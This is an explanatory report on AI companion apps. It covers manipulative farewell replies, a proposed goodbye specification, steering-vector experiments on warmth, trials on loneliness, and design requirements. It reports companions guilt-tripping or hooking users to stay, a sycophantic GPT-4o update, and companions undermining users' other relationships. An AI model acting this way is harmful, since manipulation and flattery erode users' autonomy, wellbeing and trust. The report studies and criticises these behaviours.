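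An interview from Chen and Hiniker suggests how a companion's neediness might affect an attached user. A student decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again years later to find her old chats for the researchers, the companion told her it had missed her.

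### Why complaints won't catch the curiosity hook

Manipulative replies to a goodbye can drive customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app in which a user said he was leaving and the companion gave either one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. They then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to speak badly of it.

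The average intention to quit was 46 after the neutral reply, 74 after restraint, 70 after neediness and 60 after pressure. Premature exit made no clear difference, with an average of 48, and the average after the curiosity hook was 43. The intention to speak badly of the app was almost the same after the hook (35.6) as after the neutral reply (35.5).

The results on legal liability are harder to interpret. Restraint and neediness both raised the belief that the company should be liable from 58 to about 76, but 58 is oddly high for a reply as bland as "Okay. That's all for now". Whether the company deserved to be sued scored only 17 after the same reply. Premature exit raised perceived liability slightly, but this could be chance, because the tactic didn't differ from the neutral reply on the other three measures. The hook had no clear effect on either legal question.

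A provider that relies on complaints will therefore remove the wrong replies. Users will complain about the companion that grabbed someone's arm, and the provider will delete that reply but keep the hook, which holds people longest and annoys them least. Training on thumbs-down ratings could have the same effect without anyone deciding on it. Complaints would fall and sessions would stay long, and the company would see both as good news.

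When the researchers asked them directly, participants in the last experiment rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't mind it enough to leave or complain. De Freitas told Karpas (2026) in an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that people are not very good at detecting this tactic, and suggested that regulators may want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

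A revised version of the research also found that curiosity keeps people in the chat less when they perceive an intention to manipulate them, according to the summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). Teaching users to recognise "before you go" as bait might therefore weaken it. But this defence only helps people who notice the bait, and a companion with a memory store can disguise it well as a personal remark, such as "I just remembered something about your sister."

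### How far the findings reach

The participants were paid strangers, and payment may have exaggerated the hook's effect. Someone earning $3 for a chat may suspect that "one more thing" is part of the task, although nobody knew that staying longer would earn a bonus. Saying goodbye also wasn't their own idea, so some might have been happy to carry on, whereas a real user who says goodnight usually has a reason to go. The participants who got the ordinary goodbye were in the same position, so the comparison is fair, but the 82 seconds may not carry over to real apps.

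Each participant also saw only one manipulative farewell. Users who see them repeatedly may learn to ignore them or get into the habit of staying. In the last experiment, participants read about an imaginary app and reported what they expected to do, but people who are attached to a companion may put up with far more than they expect.

The studies also don't show that any company wrote these lines on purpose. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but they also list training, developers' prompts and unplanned side effects as possible causes that still need study. Their audit gives a small reason to doubt that the tactics were carefully planned. The curiosity hook was by far the most effective tactic, yet it appeared less than half as often as premature exit, which was one of the weakest. A company that had tuned its goodbyes to maximise time in the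 app would probably have used the curiosity hook more often than premature exit.

The audit's figures also predate June 2025, and many of the models have changed since. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models for behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment, including "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. The failure rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3% to 13.8% of checks within 19 months, while the rate for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and build on, stayed at around 60%. These figures cover much more than goodbyes, but they suggest that a companion product's farewells could get better or worse whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

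### A specification for a good goodbye

Researchers largely agree on the principle. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers, recommends letting conversations end naturally, with no jealousy, neediness or distress from the companion. A product team needs something more exact, which a tester can check one reply at a time:

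1. Treat any sign of leaving as a goodbye, including "gtg", "right, bed" and a second attempt after the first one failed.
2. Reply once, in one or two sentences, in the persona's usual voice. Cancellations and emergencies may need a little more.
3. Ask no questions and open no new subject. If the user needs to know something, such as a reminder he asked for, give it in full.
4. Never suggest that his leaving hurts or disappoints the character, and never describe holding him back.
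5. Make no appointment that he hasn't made himself.
6. Send no notification prompted by his having left.
7. If he may be in danger, put the offer of help in the same reply, so that he doesn't have to stay to receive it.

Some people will find the fifth rule fussy. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that cheerfully sent him off to school and added that it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. Many users would like that, but he hadn't offered to report back, so the remark made taking the evening off a bit like breaking a promise. If he had said he would tell it about his exam later, "I'd like that" would have been a fine reply.

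The rules should also leave some room for fiction. Huang and colleagues let an informed adult override their default rules, for example by asking for role-play, and a jailer in a prison story may well grab the hero's arm. But if the user writes "I'm heading off now, work tomorrow," he is speaking for himself rather than his hero, and the model should drop the scene. When the model can't tell whether the user or the hero is speaking, it should assume that the user is leaving, since a wrong guess would at worst briefly interrupt the story.

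The rules also have to hold late in a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to pressure ten models playing companions. The share of conversations with harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. The farewell audit covered only replies after four exchanges.

**An ordinary exit.** A good goodbye can still be warm. Jessie's ordinary goodbye wished people a peaceful day, and they left after an average of 16 seconds. For Mara, the dry film lover from the start, whose user is going to bed after a rough day, a suitable reply would be:

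> "Roll the credits on that one, then. Sleep well."

She knows his sister is in hospital, but this is the wrong moment to mention it, because a kind question would keep him up as surely as a guilt trip.

**A cancellation.** A user who wants to stop paying needs to know how to do it and what will happen. The app should supply these facts from its billing system, because a language model may invent a date. It should also let him cancel in the settings without discussing it with Mara at all. If he does tell her, she could reply:

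> "All right. You can cancel with the button below. Your paid features run until 14 January, and your chats stay in your account unless you delete them. Take care."

She doesn't ask why, and she doesn't offer a discount, since an offer from a character he is fond of is harder to refuse than one on a settings page. If he is deleting his account for good, the reply should sound like an ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, found that endings which users start themselves, and which are clearly final, help them reach closure. "I'll always be here if you change your mind" takes that away. A better reply would be:

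> "Then this is goodbye. Deleting your account erases our chats and everything saved about you, and nobody can restore them. I wish you well."

**An exit in distress.** Someone who is upset and wants to stop talking should be able to stop. If nothing suggests that he is in danger, Mara can let him go and mention human help once:

> "Of course, we can stop here. I'm sorry tonight is so hard. If you'd like to talk to a person, you can call or text 988 at any hour."

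That is the American crisis line, and the app has to insert the right one for the user's country. A message such as "I can't do this any more, goodbye" is different, because he may mean more than the chat. A cheerful goodnight could then be dangerous, and so could a plea to stay for the character's sake. The reply should be direct and complete:

> "That sounds as if you might be thinking about suicide. If you are, please call or text 988 now, or go to someone who can stay with you. You don't have to answer me."

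This may delay him by a few seconds, but he is the one who benefits, and he can leave without answering. Clinicians should review the wording before release and decide which messages trigger it, because users will learn to ignore a crisis line that appears after every sad goodnight.

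## Choosing how warm to make a companion and what to train it for

A companion that handles goodbyes well can still spend the rest of the conversation telling its user how close they have become. Every language model has some default level of warmth, so its provider is making a choice about it, even if nobody there has considered it. Relationship-seeking is the degree to which a model expresses closeness and invites a personal bond. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set this trait to different levels in a single model and followed the users for a month.

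### Five versions of one model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which engineers add to the activations at a chosen layer while the model is running. With the right numbers, this shifts the replies towards a trait such as warmth without retraining the model:

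new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of the change in the model's behavior. At zero the model behaves as usual, a positive value makes its behavior relationship-seeking, and a negative value makes it relationship-avoiding.

To find the right numbers, Kirk and colleagues had language models write the material for about 16,000 pairs of contrasting replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or personal interest in the user, while the other avoided one. Training then adjusted the vector to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over the pairs:

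−log σ( dβ × [ log(p₁(seek) / p₀(seek)) − log(p₁(avoid) / p₀(avoid)) ] )

Here p₀ is a reply's probability in the original model and p₁ is its probability with the vector in place. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β again sets how strongly training limits drift. The training program randomly sets d to +1 or −1, adding the vector for +1 and subtracting it for −1. When it adds the vector, the quantity shrinks as the relationship-seeking reply becomes more likely and the other reply less likely. When it subtracts the vector, the opposite is true, so training makes the same vector work in both directions.

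The researchers trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, and kept the one that best combined a strong effect on relationship-seeking with little loss of coherence. They applied it to the 70-billion-parameter model with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, producing five versions that ranged from relationship-avoiding to relationship-seeking.

A system prompt asking for warmth would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to depart from its prompt. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale and steered models by less than a quarter of a point. This stability is ideal for an experiment but can be a problem in a product, because a user who asks a steered companion to be less affectionate may find that it barely changes. A provider that uses steering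 should therefore also give users a way to adjust the warmth themselves.

Before the main trials, 297 people rated and ranked conversations with different versions, on scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend". Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while the replies stayed about as coherent. This makes it less likely that anyone who disliked the warmest version was only reacting to bad writing.

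Most of the model's other abilities also changed little, with all five versions scoring within 2–5% of the original on standard tests. But the average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% over a slightly wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5. A provider that makes its companion warmer should therefore expect it to agree more often with users who are wrong, and test for that separately.

### What a month with each version did

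In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the rest debated government policy. The model also received summaries of earlier conversations for a random half of the participants, much like a companion's memory store. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

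The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale unless it states otherwise.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | None detected | None detected |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with every version, faster with warmer ones |
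| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose with every version, faster with warmer ones |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Settled after the first week |
| Mood just after a chat | +2.5 | The benefit shrank |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for intentions at the start |
| Emotional and social health | None detected | Compared at the end, adjusting for health at the start |

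Over time, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the warm versions would have lost their lead after about twelve more conversations, but nobody has tested this.

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. A provider that tunes warmth by asking testers what they like will therefore tend to choose the level that also produces the most attachment. Many models are already close to that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale, and placed the median 2025 model at a λ of 0.28.

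Kirk and colleagues explain the results with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Over the month, liking for the AI and sadness both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more without growing sadder at the end of the week. The remaining 23% liked it less but felt sadder, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person shows this pattern. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people who discuss emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model are compared with people who discuss politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

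"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The sorting depends only on whether each person's line slopes up or down, however slightly. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and they might have felt similar sadness at the end of any regular activity, such as an evening class. A six-point difference on a 100-point scale is also small, although these chats were brief and daily, while some companion users talk for hours.

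The study also measured behaviour. After the last task, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish there or spend a few more minutes, unpaid, saying goodbye. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single conversation. But people also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version, so this measure showed no overall difference between warm and cold versions.

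Warm versions did no more good for users' health than cold ones, and no detectable harm. The main trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether either version was better than no AI. It does suggest that the topic of conversation matters. People who discussed their feelings every day ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had chatted only once, the policy debaters had improved, while those who discussed their feelings had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as more a missed benefit than a direct harm, and warn that participants weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

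Participants noticed when the model had memory, which companion products often sell as an upgrade, but it didn't make the model more likeable or engaging and had no effect on their health.

A provider can reuse the method but not these values of λ, because the scale is specific to one vector in one fairly old model. The method is to have people rate the warmth of several versions and to test at least three levels for weeks, since testing only two would miss a peak in the middle.

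### Why trials of loneliness disagree

Some experiments find that companions relieve loneliness, and one very large trial finds the reverse. The studies differ in how long they lasted and what they compared the chatbot with.

Most of the favourable results cover short periods. In experiments described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to another person. A helpful but unempathetic chatbot had a smaller effect, which suggests that warmth accounts for part of the benefit. People who chatted every day for a week felt better each time, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) notes that the benefit didn't build up from one session to the next. De Freitas, one of the researchers, calls the relief acute rather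 than durable.

In a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. After two weeks, though, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

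De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats, so the comparison may not have been quite fair. First-year students are also surrounded by possible friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

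In the most worrying trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov puts the sample at 12,365 and reports that people had found the conversations pleasant. User ratings of each chat would therefore not have alerted a provider to the harm.

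With a sample that large, the trial planned in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) aimed to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations, which one person would hardly notice. The plan offered two explanations for a bad result: such talks might encourage brooding, and they might replace time with people. The researchers never saw the conversations, so it is hard to tell what caused any brooding. Many participants were also doing something they wouldn't have chosen to do, and the tools were mostly general assistants not designed for the purpose. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who got a wellness companion did better than those who didn't.

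Heavy use is harder to interpret because users choose it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an early four-week trial that assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found that voice had modest advantages over text, but that these faded with longer use. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on loneliness, contact with others, emotional dependence and problematic use.

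Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use chatbots more, and either could explain that pattern. Year-long surveys are consistent with both explanations. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt.

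Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more at the end, and the heavier users at the end spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The links are weak, and the final survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. For example, a falling-out with friends could lead someone to see people less, feel worse and use chatbots more.

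Based on the trials, a provider can reasonably expect a warm companion to cheer people up for an hour, but has little reason to promise that it will cure loneliness. The trials also show why a company can't judge its product by watching its heavy users or by asking people how they feel straight after a chat.

### What to train it for

Companies usually train models on people's preferences about single conversations, which is where relationship-seeking models look best. Such training went badly in an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model whose retirement later upset many users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

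OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from the usual automated tests looked fine, and users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' response.

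The comparison test couldn't have caught the problem, because it measured roughly what the training had already optimised, which was whether people liked the replies at the time. Thumbs-down ratings are still useful for finding broken or offensive replies, but a provider should give them little weight when deciding whether a reply was warm enough or should have disagreed with the user.

**Retention**, the share of users who keep coming back, covers a longer period and is clearly linked to revenue. But it measures how much people want to use a product, rather than how much they enjoy it or benefit from it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used the relationship-seeking versions came away wanting future AI companionship more, even though the appeal had faded, and a provider would have counted that as success. Among Zhang and colleagues' participants, the heaviest users at the start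 were the most likely to still be using chatbots a year later, and sustained heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. A user who stops because he has made friends also counts as a failure under this measure.

**Expert ratings** come from clinicians or trained reviewers who read conversations and score them against a written standard. These reviewers can catch flattery and clinging that users enjoy, as OpenAI's testers partly did. Their ratings are expensive, so a provider will probably train a second model to imitate them, and then has to check that the companion hasn't learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Experts can also prefer replies so careful that users wouldn't want to talk to the character. A reviewer who reads only one evening's chat also can't see patterns that develop over weeks, such as a user cancelling dinner with his sister three weeks in a row.

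**Delayed wellbeing reports** come closest to measuring what the user is supposed to gain. The provider asks people weeks later how lonely they are, how much time they spend with others, or whether they are glad of the time they spent with the companion. These reports are useless for training individual replies, because a month may contain a thousand replies and nobody can tell which of them made a user lonelier. They work much better for choosing between whole versions of the companion. Even then, the French plan needed about 4,000 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, so most start-ups could not detect effects that small.

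The wording of the questions matters as well. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots. The 74 who said they felt dependent on chatbots did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing scales. They were mostly thinking of chatbots that did their work for them, and companion users may answer differently. But a provider that relied only on a published scale could miss people who already think they have a problem, so it should also ask users directly whether they feel dependent. The questions should come from outside the chat, since people may not want to tell a character they are fond of that it is bad for them.

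Developers could sensibly use expert ratings to train the replies, delayed reports to decide which version to release, and thumbs-down ratings to find faults. Session length and retention are still worth monitoring, because a sudden jump in either is a reason to find out what changed.

### A launch decision

Suppose Mara's provider has built a warmer version of her. It gives the new version to 10,000 randomly chosen adult users for six weeks and keeps another 10,000 on the current one. Two weeks after the test ends, it emails everyone in both groups, including those who have left, and asks whether they are glad of the time they spent with Mara. In each group, 4,000 people answer. All the figures are invented.

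| Measure | Current version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily session | 24 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Rated replies with a thumbs-up | 78% | 83% |
| Users still active after six weeks | 41% | 44% |
| Users glad of the time they spent | 64% | 58% |

The first three rows favour a launch, but the drop in the last row is too big to be chance. With 4,000 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about two points either way, so the true fall among people like those who answered is probably between four and eight points.

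Combining minutes of use and the share of users who are glad of them into one score would let longer sessions offset more regret. Multiplying the two gives 15.4 "good" minutes a day for the current version and 16.8 for the warmer one, so the warmer one scores higher even though the minutes that people weren't glad of rose from 8.6 to 12.2, or by about 41%. Training on this score would also push the model towards longer sessions. The provider should instead set a floor before the test starts, for example that no version is released if the share of glad users falls by more than two points.

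Next, the provider should find out which users regret the time they spent with Mara. It should group them by how much they used Mara in the month before the test, because the warmer version may have turned light users into heavy ones. Suppose the share of users who were glad of the time they spent fell from 55% to 38% among the heaviest tenth, and from 65% to about 60% among everyone else. The warmer version would then have hurt the heaviest users most, and they may well also pay the most.

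The provider should keep the current version, but it doesn't have to give up on warmth, because the new Mara probably differs in several ways. She may joke more, remember more, use more endearments and ask more questions late at night. The team can test these changes separately and might find that people continue to appreciate the jokes. In the meantime, the provider will keep three fewer users in every hundred than it would have with the warmer version.

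### Letting adults choose

Some users will want the warmer Mara anyway, and they have a good case. Adults read romances, keep pets and drink wine without having to prove that their health improves. The warm versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial made people feel a little better after each chat and did them no measurable harm. De Freitas argues that attachment to a companion can be beneficial, and that designers should remove simulated distress and guilt while keeping empathy and steady availability. He also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from taking their own lives. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Eugenia Kuyda, speaking as Replika's chief executive, went further and claimed that companions can make people happier and that this happiness can spread through the rest of their lives.

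Kirk and colleagues' findings weaken one part of this case, the claim that people who keep choosing a warm companion must be getting something out of it. Some participants wanted the AI more while enjoying it less, and a month of exposure raised people's appetite for AI companionship without improving their health. What users had been using partly shaped what they preferred. The warm version's advantage is also largest on the first evening, when someone may be picking a warmth setting.

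Adults should still be able to have a warm companion, since the average effects are small and many people's enjoyment and attachment grew together. But the evidence justifies starting everyone at a moderate setting, below the level testers like best, and letting them raise it themselves. After a month, the company could use a plain settings screen to ask whether they want to keep their current level. If a user turns the warmth down, Mara should keep her name, memories and taste in films, and she shouldn't sound hurt.

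## Design requirements proposed for trustworthy companions

Letting adults choose how warm a companion is respects their judgement only if the rest of the product does too. Users can't choose freely if the character begs them to stay, or if they learn the price only after they have grown attached. Researchers, campaigners and companies have all proposed rules for what a companion should and shouldn't do. Their proposals overlap considerably, but few include a way to check whether a product complies.

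### Minimum conditions for a relationship with software

The most careful argument is in *The Code That Binds Us*, a 2024 conference paper by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, mainly Google researchers. They look for conditions that any acceptable relationship with an AI must meet, rather than describing an ideal one, because people want different things from such relationships. They borrow four values from philosophers' work on relationships between people.

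The first value is benefit. A friendship needn't be good for someone every day, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it. Developers should therefore test for harmful replies and bad advice before release, then study how any they fail to prevent affect people over time.

Flourishing concerns whether, over the long run, the relationship leaves users room to become the people they want to be. A companion that always agrees gives users no reason to question themselves, and they may come to expect other people to be as agreeable. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who liked being in control and said that "a robot has no bad updates", but Replika's early 2023 update took away features that some users had.

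Autonomy depends on consent, which is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, acts without coercion and knows the relevant facts. Emotional dependence undermines consent because leaving no longer feels like a real option. The imbalance of power is also greater than between two people, because a user who feels betrayed can't shame the companion or hurt it by withdrawing trust. Developers should not try to create dependence, and should test for dependence they didn't intend. Manzini and colleagues suggest therapists as a model because therapists' professional rules combine friendliness with emotional distance.

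The last value, care, applies to the company. Suppose a visually impaired man turns down a place on a support programme because his assistant already helps him get around the city. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, he has lost both. A company that lets people depend on it this much should reduce the harm when it ends the service, ask users what they need, and avoid areas where it lacks the competence to help.

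Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the rules they take from friendship may not suit people who want an AI precisely because it isn't human. This limitation matters less for care than for the other values, because a company would owe its customers a duty of care even if nobody thought of the product as a friend.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a more basic objection. According to Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, he argues that marketing digital companions as a solution to loneliness is profoundly unethical because they offer only an illusion of social connection. If he is right, meeting design requirements would not make it ethical to sell a product that way. His argument is most convincing when a care home buys chatbots and cuts back on visitors, and less so when an adult knows what he is talking to and likes it anyway.

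### Design choices behind the harms

Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not the Solution to Loneliness*, treat the harms as a technological problem that developers could have foreseen and prevented. They blame four design choices, which Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*, summarises:

- humanlike voices and avatars
- training that makes the companion affirm whatever the user says and feels
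- made-up personal stories that encourage users to confide in return
- game mechanics, such as rewards for chatting every day

The made-up stories exploit social penetration, the process by which two people grow close as each reveals more to the other. Chen and Hiniker use the same theory to suggest a remedy. People adjust when someone becomes more or less intimate with them, so a companion could match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. It should also stop ending every message with a question, since loving partners don't do this.

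Matching the user would have helped one participant, whose companion turned every topic into sex. When she complained, it told her that their relationship had already reached that stage. But matching wouldn't help a man who declares his love on the first evening, because the companion would declare its love too. A provider also needs an upper limit, such as the moderate default for warmth.

Raedler and colleagues propose stricter remedies, according to Iyer. The interface should state that a companion is no substitute for human contact. Regulators should limit the time people spend with companions, as they do with gambling, require companies to screen users for vulnerability, and punish health claims that lack clinical evidence.

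The rule on health claims is the easiest to defend. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's app-store description promised better mental well-being, which is more than the trials on loneliness can support. Screening is much harder to justify. Replika's sign-up survey already asks about mental health, and a company that knows which users are lonely can use this to protect them or to sell to them. Screening could also turn away the people with the most to gain. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and sorted them into several types because companions affect people differently. A single screening test at sign-up would suit some of these types badly.

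All Tech Is Human, an organisation that brings together people working on responsible technology, focuses on what companions say. In *AI Companions*, Polgar and Ferentinos list phrases that should alarm a reviewer, including "You don't need anyone else" and "I'm the only one who understands you." They also object to "I'll always be here for you", which no company can guarantee. They want companions to show restraint, rather than become more intimate, when a user is grieving, in crisis or using the app obsessively. They want companies to take emotional harm as seriously as a security breach.

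They based these recommendations on feedback from their community, including a survey of 108 people that they describe as non-scientific. The survey can show what worries people in the field, but not whether banning a phrase makes anyone less dependent. The list is still useful because a tester can search thousands of replies for such phrases in minutes.

Two other efforts are less immediately useful to a product team. The FAIR framework (freedom, authenticity, intentionality and responsibility) is based on Jean-Paul Sartre's philosophy. It would add deliberate friction, such as prompts that make users think about what they want from a conversation, but its proponents still have to turn these values into working mechanisms. IEEE, the engineering standards body, published IEEE 7014, a general standard on emulated empathy, in 2024. It later began a separate project, P7014.1, on general-purpose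 AI that acts as a partner, which is closer to what a companion does.

### What developers promise, and the evidence that they deliver

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The framework matters to companion products because many people use ChatGPT as a companion, and because smaller companies can borrow from the *Model Spec* (2025), which is in the public domain.

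According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection covers how a model should use memories and other context to work out what someone wants.

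These values would rule out a guilt trip at bedtime, but they are less helpful in harder cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports two changes that concern companionship more directly. The company revised its Model Spec to say explicitly that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships, and it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The added test fills part of the gap in testing that let the flattering GPT-4o update through.

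A published rule shows only what a company wants its model to do. When OpenAI released the new Model Spec, it said that its current models did not yet fully follow it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides some evidence of improvement. After an update prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of the company's standards. But a 70% reduction could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%, and OpenAI set the standards itself.

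The constitution that Anthropic published for its model, Claude, in January 2026 says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they get real value and not out of compulsion. Claude may support people emotionally, but should show that it cares about their having other sources of support. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Its *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations to find how often Claude undermined users' judgement, and reports that the potential for this appears to be growing.

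Outside tests give a more mixed picture than the companies' principles. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and used a language model to score the conversations. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. These evaluations also covered subjects such as learning and health, and the models did relatively well on emotional support, so the figures aren't failure rates for companions. The models differed by 38.6 points in avoiding harm but by only 15.9 points in helpfulness. Companion providers should therefore compare underlying models on harmful behaviour before choosing one, because the models may all seem about equally pleasant.

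Dedicated companion companies have promised less, or different things. In December 2024 Character.AI announced that it would notify users after an hour and add a disclaimer to its chats that the character isn't a real person. Outsiders can easily check both. The terms of Replika and the other four apps in Rauh and colleagues' audit imply that users are responsible for their own safety and even for what the model writes. The audit also tested how the apps respond when someone leaves. When the researcher said he was unsubscribing and deleting the app, Replika's character asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" This was a single message, but Replika's store page promises to look after people's well-being.

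### One list, with a way to pass or fail

The table combines these proposals into nine requirements. Each pass condition describes something a reviewer can observe, because any company could claim to meet a condition such as "respects autonomy". The failures come from Rauh and colleagues' audit unless the table names another source.

| Requirement | Pass condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
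| Honest identity | The chat screen always shows that the character is an AI. If the user sincerely asks, it says so, even in the middle of a story | Linky didn't make clear which notifications came from humans and which from AI characters |
| Free exit | Replies to a goodbye follow the rules given earlier. The user can cancel or delete in the settings without talking to the character | Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" |
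| No claimed need for the user | Outside a story the user has chosen, no message says or implies that the companion suffers without him | Some apps expressed worry when the user had been away |
| Limits on unprompted contact | Messages stay off until the user asks for them. He chooses the subjects and hours, and one switch stops them all | Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens |
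| Support for other relationships | The companion never competes with the people in the user's life or runs them down, and it helps when he wants to see them | In Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion messaged a woman visiting her boyfriend, "I could be better" |
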